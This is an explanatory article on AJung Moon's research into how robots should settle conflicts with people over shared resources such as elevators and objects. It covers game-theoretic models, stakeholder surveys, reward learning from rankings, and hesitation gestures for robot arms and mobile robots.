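# AJung Moon on how robots should resolve conflicts with people over shared resources

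## What a conflict over a shared resource is, and why yielding raises an ethical question

AJung Moon, a roboticist at McGill University in Montreal, studies what a robot should do when it and a person need the same thing at the same moment. In one of her main examples, a delivery robot taking a package from the mailroom to the boss upstairs finds someone already waiting at an elevator that can take only one of them. Moon described the case for general readers in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), where the package may or may not be urgent, and the person may be carrying something heavy, using a wheelchair, or already inside when the doors open. In Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?*, the robot cannot ride with anyone for safety reasons, so the two must take turns whatever the size of the elevator.

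A resource conflict arises when a person and a robot want something at the same time that only one of them can use. Saying that a robot wants an elevator, a tool or a patch of floor means only that its current task requires it. In *What should a robot do?*, a master's thesis with the same title as the later article, Moon (2012) traced such conflicts to the sharing of spaces and objects, and noted that people easily resolve them among themselves with words and gestures. To yield is to let the other party use the resource first. At an elevator, a yielding robot would tell the person to go ahead and then take the next ride.

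The stakes of one such encounter are low, usually half a minute of somebody's time. But unlike a person who holds a door for a stranger, whoever programs a delivery robot decides for everyone the robot will ever meet, including people who cannot take the stairs and people who are late for something important.

### Four separate questions

When a robot and a person need the same resource, we can ask whether the robot is safe, whether the person can read its intention, who ought to go first, and who gets to decide that. Answering one of these questions leaves the others open, though it is easy to mistake that answer for an answer to all of them.

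In an interview with Cole (2020), in *The Cobot Experience*, Moon explained that many industrial robots halt immediately, and often abruptly, when someone seems to be in the way. This can prevent a collision, but it doesn't show people what the robot will do next. A robot standing motionless beside an elevator might be waiting its turn, broken down, or about to roll forward. Moon developed hesitation gestures to make that state readable. These are halting arm movements that show uncertainty about who should go first.

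A robot can also make clear what it is trying to do without settling who should have priority. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours observing delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. When a pedestrian blocked the way, the robots honked or played a recorded voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass." The request was clear, but whether the pedestrian should have moved depends on things like who was there first, who needs the space more, and what the delivery is for.

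The same robots raise the question of who decides how a robot should act in a conflict. They steered silently around dogs, signs and parcels, but honked almost exclusively at people. That difference was a design choice, and governments had allowed the robots on the sidewalk by exempting them from traffic and privacy law. Pedestrians learned of this arrangement when they encountered the robots. A company, a city, a building owner or a panel of survey respondents could each set the rule for a robot. Moon's later work adds the possibility that the person and the robot decide between themselves when the conflict arises.

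### The conflict as a game of Chicken

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for this kind of encounter, called the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other. Each would prefer that the other swerve, and both do worst if neither swerves. The conflict over the elevator has the same structure. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured, and give every result in seconds lost.

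| | Robot goes | Robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Person goes** | person 60, robot 60 | person 0, robot 30 |
| **Person yields** | person 30, robot 0 | person 10, robot 10 |

If the robot goes, the person loses 60 seconds by going too, because the two block each other in the doors and have to back out, but only 30 seconds by yielding, so yielding is better. If the robot yields, the person loses no time by going but 10 seconds by yielding, because each offers to let the other go first, so going is better. The same delays apply to the robot with the roles reversed. Two outcomes are therefore stable: the person goes and the robot yields, or the robot goes and the person yields. Game theorists call these outcomes Nash equilibria, because neither side could save time by changing only its own choice.

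The two outcomes are equally efficient, since the sides lose 30 seconds in total in each. If both sides yielded, they would lose only 20, but that outcome is unstable because either side could save its 10 seconds by going. There is also an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random, going with a probability of one in four. A side that goes then loses an average of 15 seconds (a quarter of 60), as does a side that yields (a quarter of 30 plus three quarters of 10), so neither gains by switching. This treats the two sides alike, but they clash in one encounter out of sixteen.

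These payoffs don't determine which outcome is fair. They would be the same whether the person had been waiting for five minutes or had just walked up. It is also unclear whose time the robot's seconds represent, since the loss from its delay falls on both whoever is expecting the package and whoever pays for the robot. An urgent delivery could be given a larger number, but choosing that number requires an ethical judgment about how many seconds of a stranger's time the delivery is worth.

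In this game, the person's best reply is always to go if they are certain that the robot will yield, and to yield if they are certain that it will not. This matters for design because anyone who fixes the robot's behavior beforehand, and lets it become known, has in effect picked the outcome for both parties. The Seoul sidewalks come close to the case where the robot will not yield. People there are tacitly expected to make way, an expectation Cheon and Shin call "robot privilege."

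### The robot that always yields

Most designers have chosen the opposite outcome, in which the robot yields. Soni and Fox noted in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) that engineers commonly program automated vehicles to yield to pedestrians unconditionally. In factories, the abrupt stop works in much the same way whenever the person keeps moving. The rule also appears in test procedures. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) describes trials for robots that move among people. In one, a robot must wait outside a narrow doorway if the person gets there first. In another, the robot goes ahead only after the person has waved it through.

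The most obvious argument for this default is safety. A robot that always gives way does not need to estimate how hurried or determined a person is, and if its sensors are wrong, the usual result is a delay rather than an injury. People can also learn the rule quickly because it has no exceptions.

The other argument is that people should come before machines. A person at the elevator has somewhere to be and may have a sore back. The robot has only its errand, so its claim to the elevator depends on the people the errand serves. Many people seem to agree that people should come first. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 online participants videos of a humanoid delivery robot at an elevator too small to share. Participants accepted the robot less when it entered first, and less when it commanded them to give way. They saw the robot only on video,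 and 93% had no previous experience with robots, so the result concerns what people expect of a robot that is unfamiliar to them. It is still a reason for caution in a building where many people will be meeting a robot for the first time.

The Seoul fieldwork shows that when a robot holds its course, the burden falls on people. They have to be, as Cheon and Shin put it, "quick enough to move, aware enough to notice", and some people on a sidewalk are neither. If someone has to wait, a machine that feels nothing seems the natural choice, and this is probably the best argument for having robots yield by default.

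The rule that puts people first is weakest when the robot's errand matters. Babel and colleagues gave the example of a hospital robot carrying urgent medication. If it waits for every visitor who wants the elevator, the rule puts a visitor's convenience before a patient. The argument for human priority doesn't support that, since there are people on both sides. Designers also can't count on bystanders to notice and step aside. In earlier experiments cited by Babel and colleagues, people were less willing to help a robot whose task competed with their own, even when they considered the robot's task more urgent. In Babel and colleagues' own study, however, most participants gave priority to a robot that asked politely, provided a text had led them to expect an assertive one. The researchers suggested that the public may need to learn to regard robots as equals in such settings. That is a lot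 to ask of people for the sake of smoother deliveries, and a clearly marked emergency robot might require much less of them.

Always yielding can also stall a robot's work. In the Chicken example, the robot loses 30 seconds to each person who arrives, so after yielding to ten people in succession it is five minutes behind and still on the ground floor. Roboticists use the term Freezing Robot Problem for the general case, in which a robot with very cautious safety rules makes little or no progress in a shared space. Pedestrians make the problem worse once they learn that they can push in front of the robot at any time.

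Soni and Fox tested a remedy on a small self-driving vehicle. Their controller plays Chicken repeatedly as the vehicle and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. At each step it chooses between fast and slow. It becomes more likely to slow down as the gap closes, but there is always some chance that it won't yield. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of the vehicle. The pedestrian won 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle 43%, so the vehicle did get through. Both sides moved very slowly, the vehicle at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and a passenger could cut the power at any time and did so three times. The pedestrians in those cases said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

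Three incidents are weak evidence, and the experiment included no always-yielding vehicle for comparison, but the game does predict this behavior when one side is sure to stop. The remedy raises its own ethical problem. It works because the pedestrian faces a small risk of being hit, or at least of having a vehicle come uncomfortably close, and a city might reasonably prefer slow deliveries to that risk.

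Moon told Cole that a robot that always yields is "highly frustrating in terms of human-robot interaction". She was talking about collaborative robots, which work next to people without a barrier. The remark makes sense there, because a robot that keeps backing off also delays the person sharing its task. A stranger at an elevator shares no task with the robot and may be quite happy to have it wait, so the objection is weaker in that case.

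How a robot gives way also matters, because a robot that stops in a corridor avoids a collision but may still block the corridor. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) compared four robot behaviors in narrow spaces, in research on emergency evacuations. People preferred a robot that moved out of the way. A robot that froze came third, ahead only of one that took the shortest path, which people found the most obstructive and selfish.

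### Moon's work and its scope

Moon took up these questions as a graduate student in mechanical engineering at the University of British Columbia. For her 2012 master's thesis, she gave a robot arm hesitation gestures and compared them with the abrupt stop. That year she also co-founded the Open Roboethics initiative (ORi). According to Cole, it began as a student-led collaboration between her university and researchers in Genoa. In April 2012, she and four colleagues presented the idea as work in progress at We Robot, a conference on robots and the law, in Miami. ORi set out to open robot design and policy to stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in how a robot behaves, such as users, bystanders, makers and policymakers. In Motherboard's *How to teach manners to a robot*, Moon said that ORi's surveys of public attitudes should inform both robot designers and policymakers. The group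 later became the Open Roboethics Institute, a Canadian nonprofit that offers training and free resources on the ethics of robotics and AI.

The group presented its elevator pilot next, at the 2013 We Robot conference at Stanford, with a robot it had trained on survey answers about who should ride first. Moon's doctoral thesis, *Negotiating with robots* (2017), returned to gestures, this time with a robot that could respond to what the person did. By March 2020 she was a professor at McGill. A journal article, *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (2021), presented the motion generator from the thesis and an experiment comparing it with a robot that only stops. She is now an associate professor, according to *AJung Moon*, her profile page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

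Moon's own studies of resource conflict concern elevators and reaching for objects. The findings about sidewalks and road crossings come from other researchers working with other machines, and they apply to her cases only as far as the situations are alike. She did not test doorways either. Cole, the interviewer, raised that example in 2020, when he imagined two extremely polite people stuck forever at a doorway, each insisting that the other go first. Moon answered that a designer can adjust how readily her robot yields and how persistently it negotiates for its turn. She had not yet studied the effects of changing those settings.

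## Asking stakeholders what the robot should do: the elevator study

One way to decide how a robot should act in a resource conflict is to ask people what they find appropriate and design the robot to follow their answers. Moon had already surveyed people about robots before the elevator study. *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 2011) reported how more than 250 experts and laypeople answered online questions about robots in war and in the care of older people.

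Moon and colleagues used a survey platform called N-Reasons, from the Centre for Applied Ethics at the University of British Columbia. Respondents answered yes, no or neutral and had to give a reason, either by writing one or by voting for one an earlier respondent wrote. In an ordinary survey, experts draft the options and so influence what respondents consider, which the team wanted to avoid. Later respondents wrote fewer new reasons and mostly voted for existing ones. The team took this as a sign that the list of reasons was sufficient, though not necessarily complete.

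One question was whether remote-controlled Predator drones should carry lethal weapons in combat. Of 300 people, 53% said no, 35% said yes and 12% were neutral. Among those who said no, 33% worried that distance would cut operators off morally from what they were doing, 22% objected that killing is wrong, and 20% doubted the promised benefits. Better evidence about the drones' performance might persuade the doubters, but it would not persuade someone who thinks killing is wrong. The respondents had chosen to take part, many through blogs and mailing lists, so the percentages describe them and not the public.

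In 2012, ORi proposed an online community devoted to such questions, whose members would share ideas and build up knowledge about robot ethics together. The We Robot program lists the proposal as a plan for "Accelerated Policy and Design Change". ORi used the elevator survey as an example of how the members' answers could be applied to an actual robot. Moon and her colleague Ergun Calisgan spoke about it in April 2013 on a panel called "Designing Values", according to Robohub's *We Robot* (2013).

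### Eight respondents and twelve scenarios

The group asked eight people to consider twelve versions of the elevator conflict. The versions varied in whether the robot's mail was urgent, whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair, and whether the person was waiting at the doors or already inside. For each version, respondents ranked the robot's four possible actions from most to least appropriate. Moon gave the combined results in her Robohub article.

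| Action | What the robot does | Urgent mail | Non-urgent mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Says "Go ahead. I will ride the next one" | in between | most appropriate |
| Do nothing | Remains standing by the elevator | least appropriate | in between |
| Refuse to yield | Says it has urgent mail, asks the person to exit, then takes the elevator | in between | least appropriate |
| Start a dialogue | Says its errand is urgent and asks if the person is in a hurry | most appropriate | in between |

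Whoever the person was, the winning action was to start a dialogue if the mail was urgent and to yield if it wasn't. Motherboard reported that the robot with non-urgent mail yielded to people who had a heavy box or were in a wheelchair, but in Moon's own account it yielded to everyone. Wheelchairs and boxes may still have changed how close the other actions came to winning.

In all twelve scenarios, the person was there first. A respondent who thinks people should have priority over robots and one who believes in first come, first served would therefore both want a robot carrying non-urgent mail to yield. A scenario in which the robot was already waiting when the person walked up would have distinguished the two views.

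The dialogue option also had an advantage over the other three because it postpones the decision. Respondents could approve of the robot's question without agreeing on what the robot should do with the answer. According to Motherboard, the robot let the person pass if they said they were in a hurry. Somebody had to program that rule, and the ranking of the opening question doesn't show whether respondents agreed with it. Moon took the preference for dialogue as a reason to build robots that negotiate.

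### From rankings to behavior

Moon's article explains the general principle of the learning method but not the exact algorithm. The group first combined the eight rankings for each scenario to calculate which action people found most appropriate and which least. It then turned the results into rewards, which are numbers that a machine learning program is trained to maximize. The most appropriate action in a scenario earned the largest positive reward and the least appropriate the largest negative one. The program repeatedly picked an action for a scenario and received the reward, until it consistently chose the most appropriate action in every scenario.

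An example with invented numbers shows what happens to disagreement when rankings are turned into rewards. The mail is urgent, and a person with a heavy box is waiting at the doors. Five respondents rank dialogue first, followed by yielding, refusing and doing nothing. The other three rank yielding first, followed by dialogue, doing nothing and refusing. A first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. An action's reward is its average score minus 1.5, the average for all four actions.

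| Action | Points from the five | Points from the three | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a dialogue | 15 | 6 | 21 | +1.125 |
| Yield | 10 | 9 | 19 | +0.875 |
| Refuse to yield | 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.875 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1.125 |

The program starts with an estimate of 0 for every action. After each attempt, it moves that action's estimate halfway toward the reward. If it tries yielding first, the estimate for yielding rises to about 0.44, the highest of any action. A program that always chose the action with the highest estimate would then yield forever, so it must sometimes try the others. The first dialogue raises the estimate for dialogue to about 0.56, the second to 0.84 and the third to 0.98. The estimate for yielding can never pass 0.875, so dialogue stays ahead from then on.

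After training, the robot starts a dialogue every time it meets this scenario. The three of eight respondents who wanted it to yield have no effect on what it does. Its behavior also doesn't reflect the narrow margin, since it would act the same way after a unanimous vote. It could instead yield in three of every eight encounters, but then nobody at the elevator would know what to expect.

The counting rule can even change the winner. If the three had put dialogue third, behind doing nothing, yielding would win by 19 points to 18, although five of the eight still put dialogue first. If only first places counted, dialogue would win. Whoever picks the counting rule decides whether a minority's low rankings can outweigh a majority's first choice. That is an ethical decision too, and the respondents in a survey like this one don't make it.

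With only 48 pairings of scenario and action, a programmer could have copied the twelve winning pairings into a table and produced the same behavior. Learning by trial and error becomes useful when there are too many situations to list, which was not the case in the pilot. Everything moral in the robot's behavior came from the rankings and the way the group combined them.

The group implemented the result on a PR2, a two-armed, wheeled research robot made by Willow Garage. Moon wrote that the robot detected which scenario was closest to its situation and then chose the action that respondents had favored. According to Motherboard, however, the robot could not recognize the circumstances by itself and relied on data that the researchers had programmed beforehand. Moon told the magazine that the experiment was "a lot dumber than you might imagine", because the group had simplified it to focus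 on the decision. Better sensors would help the robot recognize a wheelchair, but a camera cannot show that someone has a bad back or a job interview in ten minutes.

### Whose preferences count

Eight people are too few to establish what people in general want. The Open Roboethics Institute (ORi) hoped to hear from industry, government policymakers, users and academic experts, and an even split would have meant two of each. In the invented example, there would have been a tie if one respondent had changed sides. ORi nevertheless wrote that the group had "managed to input the moral and social norms of the stakeholders" into the design. The pilot showed only that rankings can be turned into robot behavior.

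A larger sample would not settle whose answers should count. The person at the elevator has to wait if the robot goes first, and the customer upstairs has to wait if it yields. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line*, had 30 participants judge, both as bystanders and as customers, a delivery robot that yielded, cut in line or kept to the order of arrival. In both roles, participants found the robot more acceptable and sociable when it yielded or kept to the order than when it cut in, even though cutting in could have brought the delivery sooner. As bystanders they responded mainly to whether the robot followed queuing norms, while as customers they cared more about being able to see what was happening to their order.

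This gives some hope of finding one rule that suits both groups. But the same 30 people played both roles, their average age was about 27, and those playing customers weren't waiting for anything they badly needed. Someone waiting for medication might be less patient with a courteous robot.

Moon conceded to Motherboard that "we can't survey everyone endlessly" about every situation and every individual. Adding five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot arrived first or whether the person is elderly, would turn twelve scenarios into 384. She suggested collecting data from sensors in people's homes and letting robots share what they learn through the cloud. That would reduce the need for surveys, but sensors record what people do, which isn't always what they think is right. The sensors would also record much that has nothing to do with robots.

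### Preference and ethics

Even if thousands of people surveyed all agreed, the survey would show only what they prefer, and they could still be wrong. Coggins and Steinert (2023) argue in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* that robots can cause problems even when they comply with social norms, and that writers on robot ethics had largely overlooked this.

In the pilot, when the mail was urgent and a person in a wheelchair was already inside the elevator, the winning action was still to ask whether they were in a hurry. Many people would hear that as a request to get out, and this person cannot take the stairs. Respondents who can climb stairs may find the question harmless. Wheelchair users would be a minority in almost any sample, so if they objected, the tally could drop their view as it dropped the three dissenters in the example. Babel and colleagues called for safeguards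 for people who need the elevator or cannot stand for long, and suggested that people should perhaps always be free to refuse a robot without fearing consequences such as shame.

Still, the survey method is reasonably defensible. When only half a minute is at stake, much of acting well is not offending people, and rankings are direct evidence of what offends them. The likely alternative is an engineer's guess. Designers could also limit what a majority may choose, such as by never letting the robot ask a wheelchair user to leave. They would have to justify such a limit by argument, and the N-Reasons format is more useful than rankings for this, because people can examine a reason and judge whether it is good.

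### Later elevator experiments

Babel and colleagues studied a similar conflict with a much larger sample. Their 335 participants imagined being the person who might have to wait, in a high-rise, while pressed for time and carrying heavy shopping. Some read that the robot would give priority to humans, and others that it would not always do so. In the first round the robot said nothing. In the second it either asked politely ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave a command ("Let me go first!"), and in either case added that the food would get cold. Participants said who they would let go first, and only then saw whether the robot went in or waited. The table shows the share of each of the six groups that would let the robot go first, without a request and then with one.

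| What the text led people to expect, and what the robot did | Appeal | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to wait, and waited | 38%, then 68% | 34%, then 50% |
| Expected to go first, and went first | 48%, then 83% | 40%, then 65% |
| Expected to wait, but went first | 34%, then 62% | 34%, then 56% |

Speaking up helped, and the increase was statistically significant in every group except the one in which a robot that people expected to wait gave a command and then waited. This fits the pilot's finding that doing nothing is the worst choice for a robot on an urgent errand. But the robot always made its request in the second round and always gave a reason, so part of the increase may come from the reason or from people seeing the scene again.

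Participants accepted and trusted the robot less when it gave a command. In all three comparisons, more of them gave way to the appeal than to the command, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The 83% figure was also not significantly higher than the 68% in the group that expected the robot to wait and saw it wait. The robot's going first in that round can't explain the 83%, because participants had already made their choice. The text they had read beforehand is a more likely cause.

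Giving way to a robot turned out to be different from accepting its behavior. At least half of the participants gave way even when the robot commanded them to. Some participants intended to go first and expected the robot to wait, but then saw it enter ahead of them. After an appeal, these people scored 5.60 on reactance, meaning anger or defiance at a threat to one's freedom, compared with 2.43 among those who had agreed to let the robot go. A company that counted only how often its robots got the elevator would miss this reactance.

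The study supports the pilot's findings that silence and orders are poor choices. It did not test the action people preferred in the pilot, ORi's dialogue, in which the robot asks about the other person's needs. An appeal is different because the robot asks for the elevator. The evidence that people prefer the dialogue still comes from eight respondents.

Researchers at NAVER LABS Europe, a laboratory of the Korean internet company NAVER, have studied robots that share elevators with people, beginning by observing how people use elevators. *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators* (Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) reports an online study in which participants distinguished between robots and people when considering personal space and priority, and preferred machine-like behavior to human-like behavior. *Investigating the Integration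 of Human-Like and Machine-Like Robot Behaviors* (Gallo, Bioche and colleagues, 2023) reports an in-person follow-up experiment in which a human operator controlled the robot. Participants liked a fixed waiting position because it was visible and predictable, but the robot still had to adapt when the situation changed. These findings support asking people about robots specifically, as ORi did, rather than copying the manners people use with one another.

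Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Waiting for the Elevator*, went on to train models that choose where a robot should wait. Experts looked at 125 computer-generated elevator lobbies with people in them and marked the acceptable waiting area in each, both for a robot that intended to yield and for one that intended to take priority. The researchers also turned social norms into maps of the lobby that the models could use. These norms sometimes conflict, since a robot should keep clear of the doors but also stand where it can see inside the elevator. The models could learn from the experts' markings how to balance the norms. The researchers found that the maps improved the models' performance on both real and generated scenes.

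This partly solves Moon's problem of endless surveys, because the models can handle lobbies that nobody has marked. But experts took the place of stakeholders, and the models learned only how the robot should stand. Its intention to yield or take priority was part of the input, so someone still had to decide whether it should yield.

NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes tests of the method on a real robot. People could often infer from its position and motion whether it would yield or go first, but when it claimed priority, they expected a clearer signal to justify this. In another experiment, most participants understood a slow backward movement with pulsing blue lights as yielding, and found it polite. They also understood a slow forward movement with an alert sound, but found it more aggressive and thought only an urgent errand justified it. Some people also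 read intentions into accidental movements. When the robot turned slightly or paused for safety, they thought it was giving way and reclaimed their turn.

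## Hesitation gestures: settling by movement who goes first

In Moon's other line of research, robot arms responded to resource conflicts with a deliberate signal modeled on what people do when they reach for the same object.

### What two people do

*Gesture, Gaze, Touch, and Hesitation* (Hart, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014), which Moon co-wrote, describes how the group recorded such conflicts. Two male undergraduates sat facing each other at a small table with a sponge in the middle. Each wore headphones and had to touch the sponge whenever he heard a tone. Two motion sensors on each man's right arm recorded his movements, including when both reached for the sponge at once. Moon told Cole that when two people reach for the same object, there are "a lot of hesitations and jerky motions" while each decides whether to yield or grab it.

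These halting movements, called hesitation gestures, show that a person has noticed the conflict, which an abrupt stop does not. They also leave open who will go first, unlike simply pulling the arm back. The group was interested in gestures partly because speech can be impractical in a factory.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, made similar distinctions with two scales that run from −1 to 1. Commitment is positive when a robot advances on its goal, zero when it stops and negative when it withdraws. Vigilance measures how much of its movement goes into checking its surroundings. Hesitance lies near zero on both scales, because the robot wavers between approaching and withdrawing. Inactivity scores −1 on both. People watched videos of a robot arm acting out hesitance, inactivity, confidence, curiosity and fear, and their most common answer for every movement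 was the intended state.

### Recognizing hesitation in a robot arm

Moon first tested whether a robot arm, which has no face or eyes, could show hesitation. In *Did you see it hesitate?* (2011), Moon, Parker and colleagues recorded people's arm movements, with and without hesitations, as they reached for a target and pulled back. The team then reproduced both kinds of movement on a robot arm with six joints. In a survey, 86 respondents watched recordings of the human and robot movements and scored whether they saw a hesitation. The results showed that people can recognize hesitation in a robot arm.

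This means movement alone can convey hesitation. But the survey asked respondents about hesitation, so they were looking for it. Someone busy with a task might not notice it.

### The Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile

Moon also used the recordings to work out which features of a movement make it look hesitant. The result was the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile (AHP), a specification of how a robot arm should speed up and slow down. According to Hart and colleagues, it consists of ratios between the accelerations at successive points in the gesture and the times at which they occur. Because these are ratios, a designer can use the same profile for short and long reaches.

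A software package that generates AHP-based gestures includes a sample run in which a robot's hand reaches toward a point 40 centimeters forward and 10 centimeters down. The hesitation begins almost 3 centimeters forward, when the hand is accelerating at 0.26 meters per second squared. Over the next 0.56 seconds, the acceleration changes smoothly to a deceleration of 0.32, about 1.24 times as large. The deceleration then fades over another 0.61 seconds, and the hand comes almost to rest 12 centimeters from where it started. If the ratio stays the same, a reach that accelerates at 1 meter per second squared would decelerate at 1.24.

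The hand's top speed during this gesture is about 15 centimeters per second. To stop it within a twentieth of a second, the robot would have to brake nearly ten times as hard as it does when hesitating, but the hand would travel less than half a centimeter further. The hesitation takes more than a second and carries the hand forward another 9 centimeters. A robot therefore needs to detect the conflict early to hesitate, and has to stop abruptly if a person's hand appears at the last moment.

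Moon derived the gesture from recordings of two young men doing the sponge task. Observers recognized it, so it isn't peculiar to those two men, but it may be only one of many ways people hesitate.

### Four motions in the software

The package runs on ROS (the Robot Operating System), a widely used set of tools for programming robots, and can produce four motions: reach and retract, abrupt avoidance, hesitate and return, and hesitate and persist. The robot reaches and retracts by default. If it receives a signal that a collision is coming, it switches to whichever of the other three motions the operator has chosen beforehand with the "mode" setting.

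| Mode | Motion | What a person reaching for the same object would see |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Abrupt avoidance, short | The hand stops dead, rests for a moment and goes back |
| −1 | Abrupt avoidance, long | The same, but the hand rests for twice as long |
| 0 | Hesitate and return | The hand slows almost to a standstill and goes back at once |
| 1 | Hesitate and persist | The hand slows down and hovers jerkily for one loop, ready to reach again if the way clears |
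| 2 to 9 | Hesitate and persist | The same, but the hand hovers for two to nine loops |

In the sample run, a loop lasts about 1.2 seconds, during which the hand moves forward 7 millimeters and then back 2. Nine such loops would take more than ten seconds, a long time for two hands to hover over one object.

Suppose the person also hesitates and pulls back three seconds after the robot's gesture began. This makes no difference in modes −2 to 0, because the robot goes back whatever the person does, or in mode 1, because the one loop is already over. In modes 2 to 9, the robot is still hovering and now reaches for the object. If the person never pulls back, the robot yields in every mode, because it tries again only when the way is clear.

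A higher mode makes the robot wait longer near the object but doesn't make it push harder. The person can affect who goes first only in the modes with persistence. Even in those modes, the robot receives only a yes-or-no signal about the collision, so it responds the same way to a wavering person as to a determined one.

### The test against the abrupt stop

Moon's master's thesis reported three studies. Study I, which consisted of a pilot experiment and six online surveys, showed that people can see hesitation in a robot's imitation of human movements. She derived the AHP from that study's recordings. Study II tested the AHP, and Study III tested its effect on people working with a robot.

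Hart and colleagues described the later two experiments. In the first, 58 people watched videos in which a researcher and a six-jointed robot arm sometimes reached for the same place. The robot either carried on and collided, avoided the collision with a typical robotic movement, or made the hesitation gesture. Viewers understood the gesture as hesitation and yielding, and found the robot more humanlike when it hesitated than when it made the robotic movement.

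In the second experiment, 24 people worked at a fast pace with a larger robot arm. The person and robot took turns reaching for a shared container of parts, with no fixed timing, and the robot used the same three responses when both reached at once. Participants again recognized the hesitation, this time while working. But compared with abrupt avoidance, the gesture did not significantly change their opinion of the robot or the team's performance. Moon and three colleagues published this work in the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction* in 2013.

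The two responses may still differ in quality despite the null result. If each of the 24 participants experienced both, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a moderately large difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The person and the robot also reached at the same time only occasionally, so the robot's response to conflicts did not affect most of the work.

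A simpler explanation for the null result is that both responses avoided the collision, and in both the robot gave up its turn. Participants who saw the gesture learned that the robot was yielding, but they would have found that out a moment later anyway. A clear signal is more useful when the other party can still affect the outcome.

### The Negotiative Hesitation Generator

Hart and colleagues pointed out that hesitation between people works in both directions. Each person watches the other and adjusts, and they settle who goes first through a short exchange of gestures. A robot that always makes the same gesture and then yields does not take part in such an exchange.

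Moon's doctoral thesis took up this problem. She first examined whether a robot's cues can influence what people do when it hands them an object. In one experiment, 96 people took objects from a PR2, the robot from the elevator pilot. The robot kept its head down, looked at the place where the handover would happen, or looked at the person's face. People reached out sooner when it looked at the handover location. The task was cooperative and involved no dispute, but the result showed that a robot's movement can change when a person moves.

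Moon then developed the Negotiative Hesitation Generator (NHG), which calculates the robot's movements in real time and reacts to the person. She designed the experiments so that spontaneous conflicts often arose. Negotiating resolved the conflicts faster and significantly improved the outcome of the shared task without endangering the user.

For *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, Moon and her colleagues identified characteristic features of the hesitations people use to negotiate, and designed the generator to reproduce them. In their experiment, a robot using the generator did better than one that only stopped. In the interview with Cole, Moon said that a person and a robot finish their tasks "much faster" when the robot negotiates than when it always yields.

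### Why the later robot did better

The most likely reason is that the later robot could sometimes go first. Suppose a person and a robot each have a share of a job and would normally finish together. They get in each other's way ten times, and whoever yields loses three seconds. If the robot always yields, it finishes 30 seconds late, and so does the job. If each yields five times, both finish 15 seconds late. The job ends sooner even though no conflict takes less time to settle.

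Moon also found that the conflicts ended faster. People may have understood the robot's intention sooner. The robot may also have saved time by staying close to the object, because it could use an opening immediately, while a robot that had gone back would have to start its reach again. Or people may have given in, which would end a conflict quickly whether or not they understood the gesture. Moon told Cole that when a very persistent robot took the place of one of the two people, the other person tended to yield to it.

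Conflicts were also occasional in the earlier experiment and frequent in the later ones, so the same benefit per conflict would have been easier to detect in the later ones. The gestures were designed differently too. A negotiating robot both hesitates and persists, so comparing it with one that just stops cannot separate the effect of the hesitation gesture from the effect of persistence.

The effects of the gesture and of persistence could be better separated by testing a robot that stopped without any gesture, waited near the object and took its turn as soon as the way was clear. If a team with this robot worked as fast as one with the NHG, the time saved would come from persistence, and the gesture would matter mainly for how people feel about the robot. If the team was slower, or people kept reaching into the robot's path, the gesture itself would be helping.

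It is also unclear how persistent a robot should be, and Moon had not yet studied this in 2020. A robot that gives up too soon is back to always yielding, and one that holds out too long could turn every conflict into a standoff.

*Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (2024) proposes a way to adjust persistence during the encounter, for a person and an automated system that negotiate a movement. The system rates its preferred movement at 1 and decides in each round how much less it will accept. The more stubborn the person is, the more it concedes. With a stubborn person it might concede 0.4 and accept a movement it rates at 0.6, while with a compliant person it might concede only 0.1 and hold out for 0.9. (These numbers are illustrative.)

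A robot arm following the rule would hover briefly when the person is determined and longer when they waver. That should prevent most standoffs. But the rule also rewards stubbornness, so the most considerate people would wait the longest, and anyone who worked with the robot for a week would probably learn to be less considerate.

### Mobile robots that back off

Other researchers have applied hesitation to mobile robots. Dondrup, Lichtenthäler and Hanheide (2013) reported a pilot study in *Hesitation signals in human-robot head-on encounters*. Reinhardt and Bengler (2021), in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, studied a robot that rolls backward at a bottleneck, such as a door, to let a person through first. They cited Moon's 2013 article as one of the origins of this movement.

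In their experiment, 50 people stood in a virtual office corridor and met delivery robots about 17 centimeters to 1.2 meters long. The participants set the shortest backward movement that would still make clear that the robot was yielding, and the speed they preferred. The average distance was 64 centimeters and the average duration about one second. Larger robots needed to move farther, but not in proportion to their size. Seen from the side, a robot half a meter long needed to back up by about 61 centimeters, and one twice as long by about 71.

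Reinhardt and Bengler had previously tested two movements, one covering 19 centimeters in one second and the other covering 54 centimeters in three seconds. People responded more efficiently to the first. The movements that participants designed in the later study covered about the same distance as the second but took about as much time as the first. The researchers concluded that duration may matter more than distance, though they had not planned this analysis.

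Participants rated the movement 4.48 out of 5 for how easy it was to understand, but the researchers had demonstrated it and explained its meaning beforehand. A stranger in a real corridor would have to work it out without that help. The speed setting also started at 1.4 meters per second, and participants may have stayed near it for that reason.

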